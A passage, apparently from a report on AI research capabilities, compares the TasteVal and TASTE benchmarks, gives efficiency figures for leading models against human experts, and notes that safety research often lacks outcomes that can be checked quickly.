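Experimental results are a more direct measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments so that programming skill would not decide the score. *TasteVal* measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem.

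Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half of their computing time and at about one thirtieth of the cost per run. It was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their performance, measured by final scores, doubles about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Even with real outcomes, conclusions about progress depend on which outcome researchers choose.

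In TasteVal, the best model outperforms experts, while in TASTE most models score near chance. The tests measure different abilities, since models in TasteVal design experiments and can learn from the results, whereas models in TASTE compare proposals and have only one chance to decide. The tests also used different models and subjects. Part of the gap could also come from the labels, if TASTE's researchers preferred proposals that would not have led to the best results. Carrying out the benchmark's 50 proposals and comparing their results would help to settle this, but it would be expensive, because the original human proposals each assumed one or two researchers working for four months.

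TasteVal's problems have scores that an experiment can improve within days, but much of AI safety research has no such score. Researchers can wait for the outcome of a sports event or a laboratory experiment, but an overly confident safety assessment might be proved wrong only after a company had released a dangerous system, too late for the result to be of use.
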